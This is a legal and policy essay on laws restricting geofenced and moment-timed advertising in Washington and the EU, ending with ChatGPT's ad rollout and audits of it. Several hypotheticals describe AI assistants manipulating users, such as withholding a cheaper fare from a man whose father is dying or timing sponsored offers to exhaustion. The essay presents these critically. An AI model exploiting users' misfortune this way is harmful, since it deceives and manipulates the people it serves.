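A resident filed the first private lawsuit under Washington's act in February 2025, against Amazon, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025). The plaintiff alleges that Amazon secretly collected location data through advertising code in other companies' apps, including the Weather Channel's. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm that follows the act, notes that the complaint doesn't allege that Amazon identified clinics or other sensitive places. A later suit concerns tracking tools on the website of Uncle Ike's, a Washington cannabis shop, and neither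 suit tests the geofence ban.

Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, published the state's first Data Privacy Report in August 2026. WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026) summarises the report's discussion of federal cases about clinic visits but mentions no case brought by Washington under its own geofence ban. In the report, Brown asks for more privacy staff and better tools, which suggests that his office has limited capacity to look for violations.

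Large advertising companies may well be obeying the law, since they can easily avoid a list of clinics and few would risk a lawsuit for the extra sales. Sherman reports that two data brokers, SafeGraph and Placer.ai, promised to stop selling location data about abortion clinics after Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to them, even without a ban. But a small operator like Copley has less of a reputation to lose.

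A legislative committee in Washington must review enforcement of the act by September 2030. It will count lawsuits, which don't measure how many ads people received. A better test would be to carry identical phones into similar clinics in Washington and in a state without a ban, then compare the ads each phone shows over the next month. If the phones from both states showed the same clinic-related ads, the ban would have had little effect.

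### Why ban a moment instead of asking

Washington's rule forbids certain messages at certain times, even if the recipient has agreed to receive them. The FTC's order against InMarket placed a similar restriction on one company. The usual alternative is to ask for consent, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would work here.

Most people agree to location-based ads long before they visit a clinic, and without imagining such a visit. According to WilmerHale, Brown's report warns that consent often amounts to ticking a box without real understanding. Asking for consent again when someone arrives at an abortion clinic would itself show them that a company knows about the visit. Sherman similarly argues that an ad in the waiting room is frightening because it can show a patient that a stranger, possibly a hostile one, knows where she is. Withdrawing consent after seeing the ad can't undo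 that fright.

A ban is also easier to enforce than a consent requirement. Investigators with access to an advertiser's account can check the geographic boundaries it set, but they would have much more difficulty establishing what thousands of people understood when they tapped "allow".

The ban only stops Bethany from using a geofence to pick out women at a clinic. Bethany might reply that its information is most useful in the waiting room, because a week later may be too late, and some women might welcome it there. But Bethany can still put the same words on a billboard or its website, where women who want them can find them.

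Flynn's free-speech objection is harder to answer. Washington's ban doesn't take sides on abortion. It would also stop an abortion-rights group from using a geofence to advertise to visitors at an anti-abortion pregnancy centre that offered ultrasound scans. But the ban on the third use depends on the subject of the message, and American courts are usually more sceptical of laws that restrict speech by subject. The bans on the first two uses should be easier to defend, since they restrict tracking and data collection. New York's ban on all geofenced digital ads doesn't single out health messages, but it covers many more harmless ones.

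Overbreadth is a problem in Washington too. Hintze (2023) notes in *The Washington My Health My Data Act* that the act defines health care services broadly. Circles of 2,000 feet around every gym, dentist and pharmacy would cover almost all of a city centre that has one on most streets. Limiting the ban to three uses narrows it a good deal. A café can still advertise coffee to people nearby, but its advertising company might have to show that it wasn't also collecting data about who was visiting the dentist next door. Slater and colleagues worry that the ban could also affect building security and traffic studies. The act exempts security, but a company that relies on the exemption must prove that it qualifies.

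A shorter list of places would reduce these problems, but someone would have to choose the places. Jules Polonetsky, head of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MediaPost after the Copley settlement that identifying sensitive locations was complex. Connecticut's short list leaves out cancer patients, who may need protection as much as psychiatric patients do.

The ban can also block messages that patients want. Someone might set a phone app to remind them to collect a prescription when they reach the pharmacy. Read literally, Washington's law forbids this, because the app would be using a geofence to send a notification related to health care. A hospital app that used a geofence to direct arriving patients to the right department might have the same problem, unless it could rely on the act's exemption for data already covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The attorney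 general seems unlikely to sue over either, but a cautious developer might still remove the feature. An exception for messages that a person has specifically requested would fix most of this without allowing Copley's ads.

### A clinic visit in the calendar

Suppose a woman in Seattle has "oncology, 10:15" in her calendar, which her AI assistant can read. At 10:40, while she is in the waiting room, the assistant sends her an unprompted message recommending a sponsored meal-delivery service for people having chemotherapy. The assistant hasn't checked her location. In another version, her calendar is empty, but she tells the assistant that she is at the oncology clinic and feels sick.

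Washington's geofence ban probably doesn't cover either version. The law defines a geofence as technology that uses "spatial or location detection" to set up a boundary around a place or to locate a person inside one. An assistant can read in a calendar entry where somebody plans to be without detecting anything. A lawyer might argue that inferring the person's location from the clinic's name counts as location detection, but there would still be no boundary.

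If the assistant checked whether the user's phone was within a set distance of the clinic before sending the ad, the ban would probably apply. A developer could avoid the ban by skipping that check, but some ads would then be badly timed because an appointment ran late or the user canceled.

Other parts of the act do apply. Its definition of health data includes "data that identifies a consumer seeking health care services", which describes both the calendar entry and what she told the assistant. It also covers health conclusions a company draws from other information. The attorney general's office gives the example of a retailer that used shoppers' purchases to predict pregnancy. The act's definition of precise location leaves out the content of communications, so her message about the clinic wouldn't count as location data but would still be health data. Slater and colleagues predicted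 in 2023 that these definitions could matter for chatbots.

The assistant's developer therefore needs a legal basis for each use of her data. It can store the appointment because she asked for a calendar, and it can use her message to answer her question about nausea. Neither service requires an ad, so the developer must disclose the specific ways it will use her data and get her consent before using the data to choose one. Sharing the data with the meal company would require a separate consent, and selling the data would require a signed authorisation that names the buyer. But a developer that chose the ad itself and shared no data would need only the first consent.

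The legality of an ad shown to a woman at a clinic would thus depend on how the company knew she was there. Her consent could make the ad legal if the company used her calendar, but not if it used a geofence, even though a calendar entry such as "oncology, 10:15" reveals more than her phone's position.

Connecticut's and Nevada's bans both require a virtual boundary, so they probably don't cover locating someone through a calendar entry either. New York's might, because its definition of geofencing includes working out whether a device is in an area from "any information stored, transmitted, or received by the device", wording that closely follows the Copley settlement. A calendar entry can be information stored on a phone, and a typed message is information the phone transmits. If a court accepted that reading, sending the ad to someone in a New York waiting room would be illegal. But the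 statute's examples are all technical signals, such as coordinates, internet addresses and cell tower connections, so a court might decide that a calendar entry is too different to count.

Even if New York's ban is read broadly, so that it covers ads delivered without a virtual boundary around the clinic, it protects people only while they are "at or within" the facility, so an AI assistant could wait to show a patient an ad until she was on the bus home.

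## European law on exploiting a person's circumstances

The European Union restricts how sellers may use what they know about a person's troubles, though it has no geofence ban like Washington's. These restrictions apply wherever the person is, so an assistant couldn't avoid them by waiting until a patient was on the way home. The EU also has consent rules that are generally stricter than American ones.

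### Consent to tracking and to messages

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any use of personal data. When a company relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The FTC later wrote the same four conditions into its order against InMarket. People can also object to direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop using their data for it.

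The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), or ePrivacy Directive, adds rules for phones. Under Article 9, a phone company may use location data only in anonymous form or with the subscriber's consent, and only for as long as necessary to provide the service. Under Article 13, a company generally needs prior consent to send marketing by electronic mail, which under the directive includes text messages. In Europe, the phone companies in the cinema experiments would therefore have needed permission both to locate people and to text them.

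For apps, the main rule is Article 5(3), which requires consent before a company reads information stored on a user's device. Like the Kochava order, it has an exception for services the user has explicitly requested, but only for information strictly necessary to provide them. An assistant couldn't rely on that exception to choose an ad.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that ads displayed among the private emails in a free inbox count as direct marketing by email, and so need consent. An unprompted sponsored message among an assistant's ordinary replies might need consent for the same reason.

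Article 9 also gives people a little control over when their location data is used. Even after consenting, a phone company's customer must be able to refuse temporarily, for a single connection or message, simply and free of charge. But this helps only people who see a bad moment coming. Someone who gets terrible news unexpectedly is unlikely to have changed a phone setting beforehand.

### Four French companies and their pop-ups

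Teemo, Fidzup, Singlespot and Vectaury collected phone locations through code in other developers' apps, much as InMarket did. Teemo and Fidzup compared these locations with those of shops to show people ads as they passed, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2018), a law firm's blog. Hunton reports that Teemo's code recorded a phone's location every five minutes. Vectaury had data on 67.6 million users from more than 32,000 apps, according to The Register's *French data watchdog withdraws probe from location data guzzling adtech biz Vectaury* (2019).

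In 2018 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, gave each company three months to get valid consent and delete the data it had collected without consent. Latham & Watkins' *What Companies Can Learn From CNIL’s Privacy Consent Cases on Targeted Marketing* (2019) reports that the apps began collecting people's locations as soon as they were downloaded, before anyone could agree, and that they asked for permission on behalf of the developer without mentioning the advertising company. It also reports that Singlespot's pop-up offered only "accept" and "accept later". According to Bird & Bird's *CNIL'S decision on vectaury*, the CNIL also objected to a new consent request that played on people's fear of missing out.

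All four companies changed their practices, and the CNIL had closed every case by the end of February 2019 without fining anyone. The new banners appeared before collection began. They stated the purpose, linked to the names of the companies receiving the data, and let people refuse and still use the app. Teemo, which had kept locations for 13 months, made them less precise in stages.

Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave told The Register that the CNIL should also have asked who had unlawfully sent Vectaury its data. Vectaury, with sales of €3.5 million, was one small company among hundreds or perhaps thousands, too many for a regulator to watch.

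The notices changed what people saw and may also have affected their choices. The drop in background location sharing that Teemo's head described in 2020 began before both the CNIL's notice and Apple's new prompts, but either could have contributed to it.

As in the InMarket case, though, a user who agreed to "targeted advertising" based on location left the advertiser free to pick the moment.

### Using a misfortune to sell

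The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies even when a seller obtained all its information about a customer lawfully. It forbids "aggressive" practices, including undue influence, and Article 9 lists what courts and regulators must consider when deciding whether a practice is aggressive. The list includes timing and location, and Article 9(c) adds the exploitation of a misfortune or other circumstance, which has four elements.

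Suppose a man tells a travel company's AI assistant that his father is dying abroad and he has to fly tonight. The assistant recommends a €900 business-class ticket and doesn't mention a €300 seat on the same plane, because the company has found that people in emergencies rarely compare fares.

The article requires a "specific misfortune or circumstance", and a dying parent is clearly one. "Circumstance" is broad, and nothing in the article requires it to last, so being stranded at an airport could qualify.

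The circumstance must be grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. The man's situation probably is, but most of the situations advertisers have used so far are not. Standing on a crowded train or walking past a cinema is unlikely to impair anyone's judgement that badly.

The trader must be aware of the circumstance. This is often difficult to show for a geofence, since a phone inside a hospital may belong to a patient or to someone working there. It is easy to show here, because the man told the assistant. It is harder when software learns by trial and error that a customer accepts expensive offers on certain evenings, and nobody at the company knows that those evenings follow his hospital visits. The company could then say it was unaware. The directive's separate protection for vulnerable groups covers what a trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee", but Article 9(c) has no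 such wording.

Finally, the trader must exploit the circumstance to influence the decision about the product. A trader that finds the man the next flight is using his situation to help him, but it would be exploiting him if it left out the cheaper seat because he was too upset to look for it.

Even then, Article 9(c) is only one factor. A regulator also has to show that the company used a position of power to put pressure on the customer, and that this was likely to make the customer buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. In a 2019 case about the Polish phone company Orange Polska, the Court of Justice held that making customers sign a contract while the courier waited was not aggressive in itself. The courier would have had to add pressure, for instance by warning that the terms would get worse if the customer delayed. A single well-timed ad that a person can ignore may not meet that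 standard.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, took a broader view in its 2021 guidance on the directive. It gave the example of a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to send emotional ads at a specific time. The Commission thought such practices could amount to undue influence, so it considers that the 2005 wording can cover timed advertising, though its guidance doesn't bind courts.

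### Two bans in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, bans certain kinds of manipulation. *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act*, by Evans and Nance, notes that the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and that the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. The European Audiovisual Observatory says the guidelines are non-binding.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions for the ban in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must be met:

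1. a company supplies or uses an AI system;
2. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
3. these aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have;
4. this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

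Timed persuasion could meet the second condition, because the guidelines describe manipulative techniques as exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. The ban can apply even if the company intends no harm, though the company may escape it if the manipulation was incidental and it took suitable precautions. This makes Article 5(1)(a) better suited than Article 9(c) to software that discovers people's weak moments by itself.

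The third condition excludes ordinary persuasion. An AI system may appeal to people's emotions if it is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information. Under the guidelines, AI-personalised advertising is also not inherently manipulative if it complies with data protection and consumer law, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The harm condition probably excludes most of the rest. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how it builds up over time and how vulnerable the person is. But as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the effect on each individual must be significant. A system that tricked a million people into wasting €10 each might fall outside the ban, despite the total loss of €10 million. The 2005 directive has no such threshold, which makes it more practical for everyday purchases.

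Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only those due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", in the wording quoted by Wiggin, a law firm. For the ban to apply, there must also be distorted behaviour and significant harm. Examples in the guidelines include an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with ads for predatory loans, and a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Grief, exhaustion and loneliness are not on the list, so the Act bans a system that exploits them only if it falls under Article 5(1)(a).

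### Limits on profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, avoids these questions about judgement and harm by banning certain data from ad targeting. Article 26(3) forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 28(2) forbids ads based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Neither ban has an exception for users who consent.

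The DSA protects a cancer patient on a social network better than Washington's law does in one way. If the network knows from her location or posts that she has visited an oncologist, it is not allowed to use this to choose her ads, whether that day or a month later. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal something sensitive, so the network can't easily argue that it knew only her location.

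But these articles apply only to online platforms, which are services that publish what their users post. A private conversation with an AI assistant is not published, so ads within it may be outside both bans. It is also unclear whether a note that someone "had a bad day" counts as health data, as a diagnosis of depression does.

### When good timing becomes exploitation

Legal scholars worried about timed persuasion well before the AI Act. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), Ryan Calo discussed a marketing study of when in the week American women feel least attractive, done so that companies could advertise beauty products at those times. Psychologists had already described biases that most people share, but Calo was concerned that a company with detailed records could find out how and when a particular person fails to act in their own interest, and design its offers around that. He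 imagined somebody getting a text from the nearest doughnut shop just when they were least able to resist.

The doughnut example fits a theory, popular at the time, that willpower runs down with use. But a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories, led by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, found an effect close to zero. Calo's argument doesn't depend on the theory, because a company can try different hours and see when it sells the most doughnuts.

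In *Online Manipulation*, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) tried to define what is wrong with exploiting a person's circumstances. They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. It has to be hidden because people who notice it can take it into account. They distinguish it from persuasion, which gives people reasons they can consider, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative.

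That seems to overestimate how much noticing a technique helps people resist it. A man who has given up gambling may know why a betting app is offering him a free bet on payday and still take it. The AI Act departs from the definition on this point. Under its recitals, a technique can be manipulative even if people are aware of it but can't resist it.

A more basic objection is that all good salesmanship depends on timing, so most selling would be manipulative if choosing a good moment were manipulation. Ice-cream vans go out in hot weather, florists advertise before Valentine's Day, and a good shop assistant can tell when a customer is ready to decide.

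I think the best answer is to ask whether the moment changes what a person needs or how well they judge. Rain makes an umbrella more useful, and a florist likewise benefits when people have a greater need for flowers. An undertaker who pushes an expensive coffin benefits from worse judgement, because a death in the family may stop a widow from comparing prices but doesn't make that coffin any better than a cheap one.

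Some moments both create a need and make it hard to choose carefully. A person locked out at two in the morning badly needs a locksmith and is in no position to shop around. Article 9(c) can handle such cases fairly well. The locksmith may answer the call and charge for the work, but may not use the customer's panic to sell a new lock when the old one is fine.

Calo's reply to the objection also relies on scale. A market trader guesses a customer's mood from the customer's face, and the customer can see the trader looking. A company can keep years of records that the customer never sees and test thousands of offers against those records. This makes exploitation easier to carry out and harder to notice, but not every use of the records is exploitative, since the same system could offer sunscreen on the first hot day of the year.

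### Insecure teenagers and a midnight curry

In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a 23-page Facebook document prepared for one of Australia's largest banks. According to the newspaper, the document said that Facebook could tell from posts, photos and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost, and how these feelings varied over the week. The document covered 6.4 million students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, some of them only 14.

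Facebook called the report misleading and said it didn't offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis with anonymous, aggregated data that nobody had used to target ads. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt low, for example by showing beauty ads to girls who had just deleted a selfie. Meta denied this. The document is therefore good evidence that Facebook staff saw teenagers' moods as a selling point, but it doesn't show whether any ads were timed to those moods.

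European law did not apply to those teenagers, but we can ask how it would apply if a social network did the same thing in the EU today. Another case is a nurse who tells her AI assistant, at ten past midnight after a double shift, that she is too tired to think. The assistant offers her an €18 curry from a sponsored delivery service.

| Rule | Ad timed to a 15-year-old's low mood | Curry offered to a tired adult |
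|---|---|---|
| GDPR and ePrivacy Directive | Needs consent, in some countries from a parent | Needs consent |
| Article 9(c) | Probably aggressive if it adds pressure | Probably lawful, because tiredness isn't grave enough |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Banned if significant harm is likely | Lawful for a single meal |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Same, since age is a listed vulnerability | Doesn't apply |
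| DSA | Banned on platforms if it uses profiling | Doesn't apply to a private conversation |

The DSA is the most useful law for the 15-year-old because nobody has to prove what she was feeling or what the ad did to her. That protection would end when she turned 18. For a 19-year-old student, a regulator would have to rely on the vaguer rules, and under the AI Act much would depend on the product, because an ad for diet pills is much more likely to cause significant harm than one for a savings account.

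The offer to the nurse seems acceptable. She is hungry, the curry is fairly priced, and most people in her position would welcome the suggestion. If the assistant tells her that it is suggesting dinner because she sounds tired, it also isn't manipulating her as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define the term.

But suppose the system learns that she orders most readily after bad shifts, and makes the same offer on three such nights a week for a year. If she accepts every time, she spends about €2,800. That could be a significant loss on a nurse's pay, and the guidelines count cumulative effects. The AI Act would still require her to have made decisions she wouldn't otherwise have made, which is close to a test of the offers' incremental effect. If she would have bought dinner anyway on two nights out of three, the relevant sum is about €940. Probably only the company has the data to work this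 out.

### Little enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have penalised a company under Article 9(c) or the AI Act for timing an ad to somebody's state of mind. Yet a company that breaks Article 5 of the AI Act risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The DSA has at least changed one large company's practice. In 2024, after campaign groups complained and the Commission asked LinkedIn for information, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target European users by the groups they had joined, which could reveal their politics or health. The complainants could see which targeting options LinkedIn offered by using its advertising tools. An assistant that decides for itself when to persuade might have no list of options for outsiders to inspect.

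It is hard to tell how well the safeguards work, even on large platforms. *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), a study for the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, concluded that the DSA had so far failed to make this more transparent. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) partly blames consumer law's weak record on the complex legal assessments that regulators must make before they can call a practice unfair. The gravity and awareness tests in Article 9(c) are a good example.

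### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

In a 2024 review of consumer law, the European Commission listed targeting that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities among the main problems, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, complained in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that companies were sorting people into categories such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior".

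The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If they pass it as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations.

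In 2025 the Commission abandoned a regulation meant to replace the ePrivacy Directive. That November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and the AI Act to reduce companies' costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

The Digital Fairness Act would extend the DSA's bans on ads that rely on profiling minors or using sensitive data to all traders, probably including developers of AI assistants. It would also ban any online interface likely to manipulate consumers and blacklist ten designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people change their minds. The Commission could add designs to the blacklist without a new law. CCIA, a technology industry group, objects in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that the proposal duplicates existing law.

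The preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the proposal's article on advertising contains no such ban. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity"), complains that the proposal also leaves tracking and the trade in personal data largely alone.

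The proposal does change who counts as vulnerable, by adding the "misfortune or circumstance" wording from Article 9(c) to the current test, which covers infirmity, age and credulity. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. But the new wording also requires the misfortune or circumstance to be grave. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can all change how people respond to commercial pressure, and few of these will be grave enough on an ordinary evening, so the nurse would gain little protection.

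The proposal would give more protection to the man whose father is dying, at least on price. It would forbid harmful personalised pricing based on profiling when the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is vulnerable. A travel assistant would probably break that rule if it raised his fare because of what he had told it. If it charged the normal fare but chose that moment to recommend business class, a regulator would still have to prove that it had pressured him.

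## Advertising in ChatGPT and other AI assistants

The travel assistant that upsells a grieving man and the assistant that offers a tired nurse a curry are hypothetical. The ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, are simpler. When a user asks something, an ad chosen mainly to match the conversation may appear below the answer. Other products already contact people unprompted or sense the room they are in, though most launched without ads.

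### From a US test to 89 countries

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). The test began in the United States on 9 February. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said ads would help pay for the expensive infrastructure that its free and low-cost plans need.

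In March OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Ads reached 31 European markets on 24 August, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries*. OpenAI left personalised targeting off at launch in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) described regulators' approach to chatbot ads as still unclear.

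OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83 countries, but it also gives 63 for September, and adding 26 to that makes 89. The same article puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. The October advertiser count may exaggerate the growth since then, because it includes everyone who had ever run a campaign.

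Revenue grew quickly too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites reports that it reached about $100 million a year within six weeks of the launch. OpenAI announced a rate of $1 billion a year in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August. These figures show that advertisers wanted to try ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many purchases the ads caused.

### Who sees the ads, and where

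According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. They do not appear on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans or in accounts for businesses and schools.

OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. To identify them, it uses the age a user gives and a model that predicts age from signals such as the topics people discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. People who aren't logged in may see ads, but only ones OpenAI considers suitable for all ages.

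ChatGPT can show one ad unit below an answer, labeled and visually separated from the text. OpenAI says ads run on separate systems from the chat model and advertisers can't change its answers. By default, ChatGPT doesn't have access to the ad, but a user can share it with ChatGPT to ask about it.

OpenAI has begun testing two other formats. One shows several pictures from one advertiser while ChatGPT generates an image, and disappears when the image is ready (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes this as bringing advertising to the processing time between prompts. The user has little to do during the wait, so the format is a little like advertising on a crowded train, where people may have bought more mainly because they were looking at their phones.

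OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced the other format, the Sponsored Agent, in September. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. Unlike a coupon, the agent can respond to objections, but the user has to start the conversation.

### What triggers an ad

OpenAI's system uses more information if the user has turned on personalised ads. The table combines the signals on OpenAI's help page with those in Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

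| Signal | Personalisation on | Personalisation off |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Yes | Yes |
| General location, language and device type | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | Yes, unless the user turns this off separately | No |
| Ads the user has hidden or clicked | Yes | No |

Advertisers can add "context hints", which describe conversations where their products may be relevant. They never see the conversations, and OpenAI says they don't receive anyone's precise location. A cinema therefore couldn't use the listed signals to target everyone within 200 metres, as the phone company did in the coupon experiment, but it could still reach someone who asks ChatGPT what to do nearby this afternoon.

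If several ads are eligible, OpenAI chooses among them with a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. Usually in such an auction, software multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. For a question about a weekend in the hills, a hotel chain might bid $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4, and a campsite might bid $3 with a score of 0.9. The campsite would win by 2.7 to 2.0 and pay about $2.22 for a click.

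The timing of ads in ChatGPT seems fairly basic. OpenAI set no fixed frequency and said ads would appear only when relevant, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. Adthena's *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026), an account by a company that analyses search advertising, found ads on the first response, although some marketers had expected them to appear only after ChatGPT had learned more from a longer exchange. In an example from MediaPost's *Marketers Starting To Identify First ChatGPT Ads*, someone asked for the best way to book a weekend away and immediately got ads for Expedia, a travel agency.

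Without personalisation, ads matched to the current conversation are close to what the FTC called contextual advertising in 2009, a category that included search ads. Using past chats and memory to choose ads adds behavioural advertising. Both also count as context-triggered persuasion when the user describes their present situation. For example, "How do I repair an umbrella?" shows only a topic, but "my umbrella just broke and I'm outside the station" also shows that now is a good time to sell the user an umbrella.

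OpenAI has not published anything that describes targeting people by mood or tiredness. But advertisers can have its system optimise for conversions, which are purchases or other actions they have chosen to count. To do this well, a system has to predict which ads will produce sales in which conversations. It might learn that people who sound rushed or upset buy more, even though nobody designed it to detect those states. A regulator would then struggle to show the awareness that Article 9(c) requires.

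### Topics without ads, and what users can control

OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. It bans political ads altogether. Health and financial companies can advertise if they meet stricter conditions, but their ads still can't appear beside a conversation about somebody's own health.

Under OpenAI's policy, a woman who tells ChatGPT that she is at an oncology clinic and feels sick should see no ad below the answer. Washington's geofence ban probably wouldn't cover that conversation, so OpenAI's policy protects her better. But OpenAI can change its own policy. In February it excluded "sensitive or regulated topics like health", and by late October its help page referred to "personal health". The newer wording might allow an ad below the answer to a general question about vitamins.

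The policy also depends on software detecting sensitive conversations. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language model can do this reliably across billions of personal questions. Showing ads on the first response makes detection harder. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel in Leeds may see an ad before they explain that their mother is in hospital there.

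A second gap is that the help page leaves open whether ChatGPT's memory of a diagnosis could affect which food ads the user sees the following week. OpenAI's rule controls where an ad appears, and a chat about dinner isn't a health conversation. In a January letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Markey's office (2026) had already objected to using intimate conversations for targeted advertising.

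ChatGPT users can hide an ad, see why it appeared, delete the data used for ads and turn off personalisation. On the Free plan they can remove ads entirely, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. The FTC's order forbids InMarket from making an app worse to punish people who refuse to share their location. That order doesn't apply to OpenAI, which can argue that the ads pay for the extra messages.

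None of these settings lets users control when ads appear, for example by blocking them after midnight. The closest is Temporary Chat, which never has ads. Like the ePrivacy Directive's right to refuse location tracking for a single connection, it helps only people who know in advance when they will need it.

### What outsiders have measured

Adthena collected almost 850,000 queries in the United States and the United Kingdom. From March to May, ads appeared on 4.47% of the US queries, according to Rijo. Answers with ads had 1.06 ads on average, compared with 3.53 in Google's AI answers. Retail and fashion made up 24% of the US queries but 39% of the ads. Ads were most frequent in logistics, appearing on 12.41% of queries, and in home and garden, at 11.99%.

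Adthena sells its analysis to advertisers, and its queries are probably more commercial than ordinary use of ChatGPT, so 4.47% may be too high for all conversations in that period. How often ads appear also varies greatly by topic and date. In September, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* that nearly half of chats about video games had ads.

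In the academic audit *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 accounts that imitated users from different income and racial groups, and ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is fewer than three ads per 100 conversations, roughly consistent with Adthena's figure. The researchers found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised.

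Accounts representing people with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, so a difference of $50,000 multiplies them by about 0.36. If the lower-income account saw ads in 3% of conversations, the higher-income account would see them in about 1.1%. The 0.98 is rounded, however, and if the true figure were 0.985, the odds would fall by only about half. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

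Communicate Online lists several possible reasons for the income result, including advertisers' targeting and differences between the simulated conversations. The result isn't evidence that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. In October three of the researchers discussed who sees ChatGPT's ads, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

The audit measured who saw ads, not whether ads appeared when a user was easier to persuade. Auditors could adapt its method to test that by asking the same shopping question from matched accounts and, in only some of them, adding that the user was exhausted or had just lost a job. If those accounts got more ads, or ads for worse deals, the system would be responding to the user's situation.

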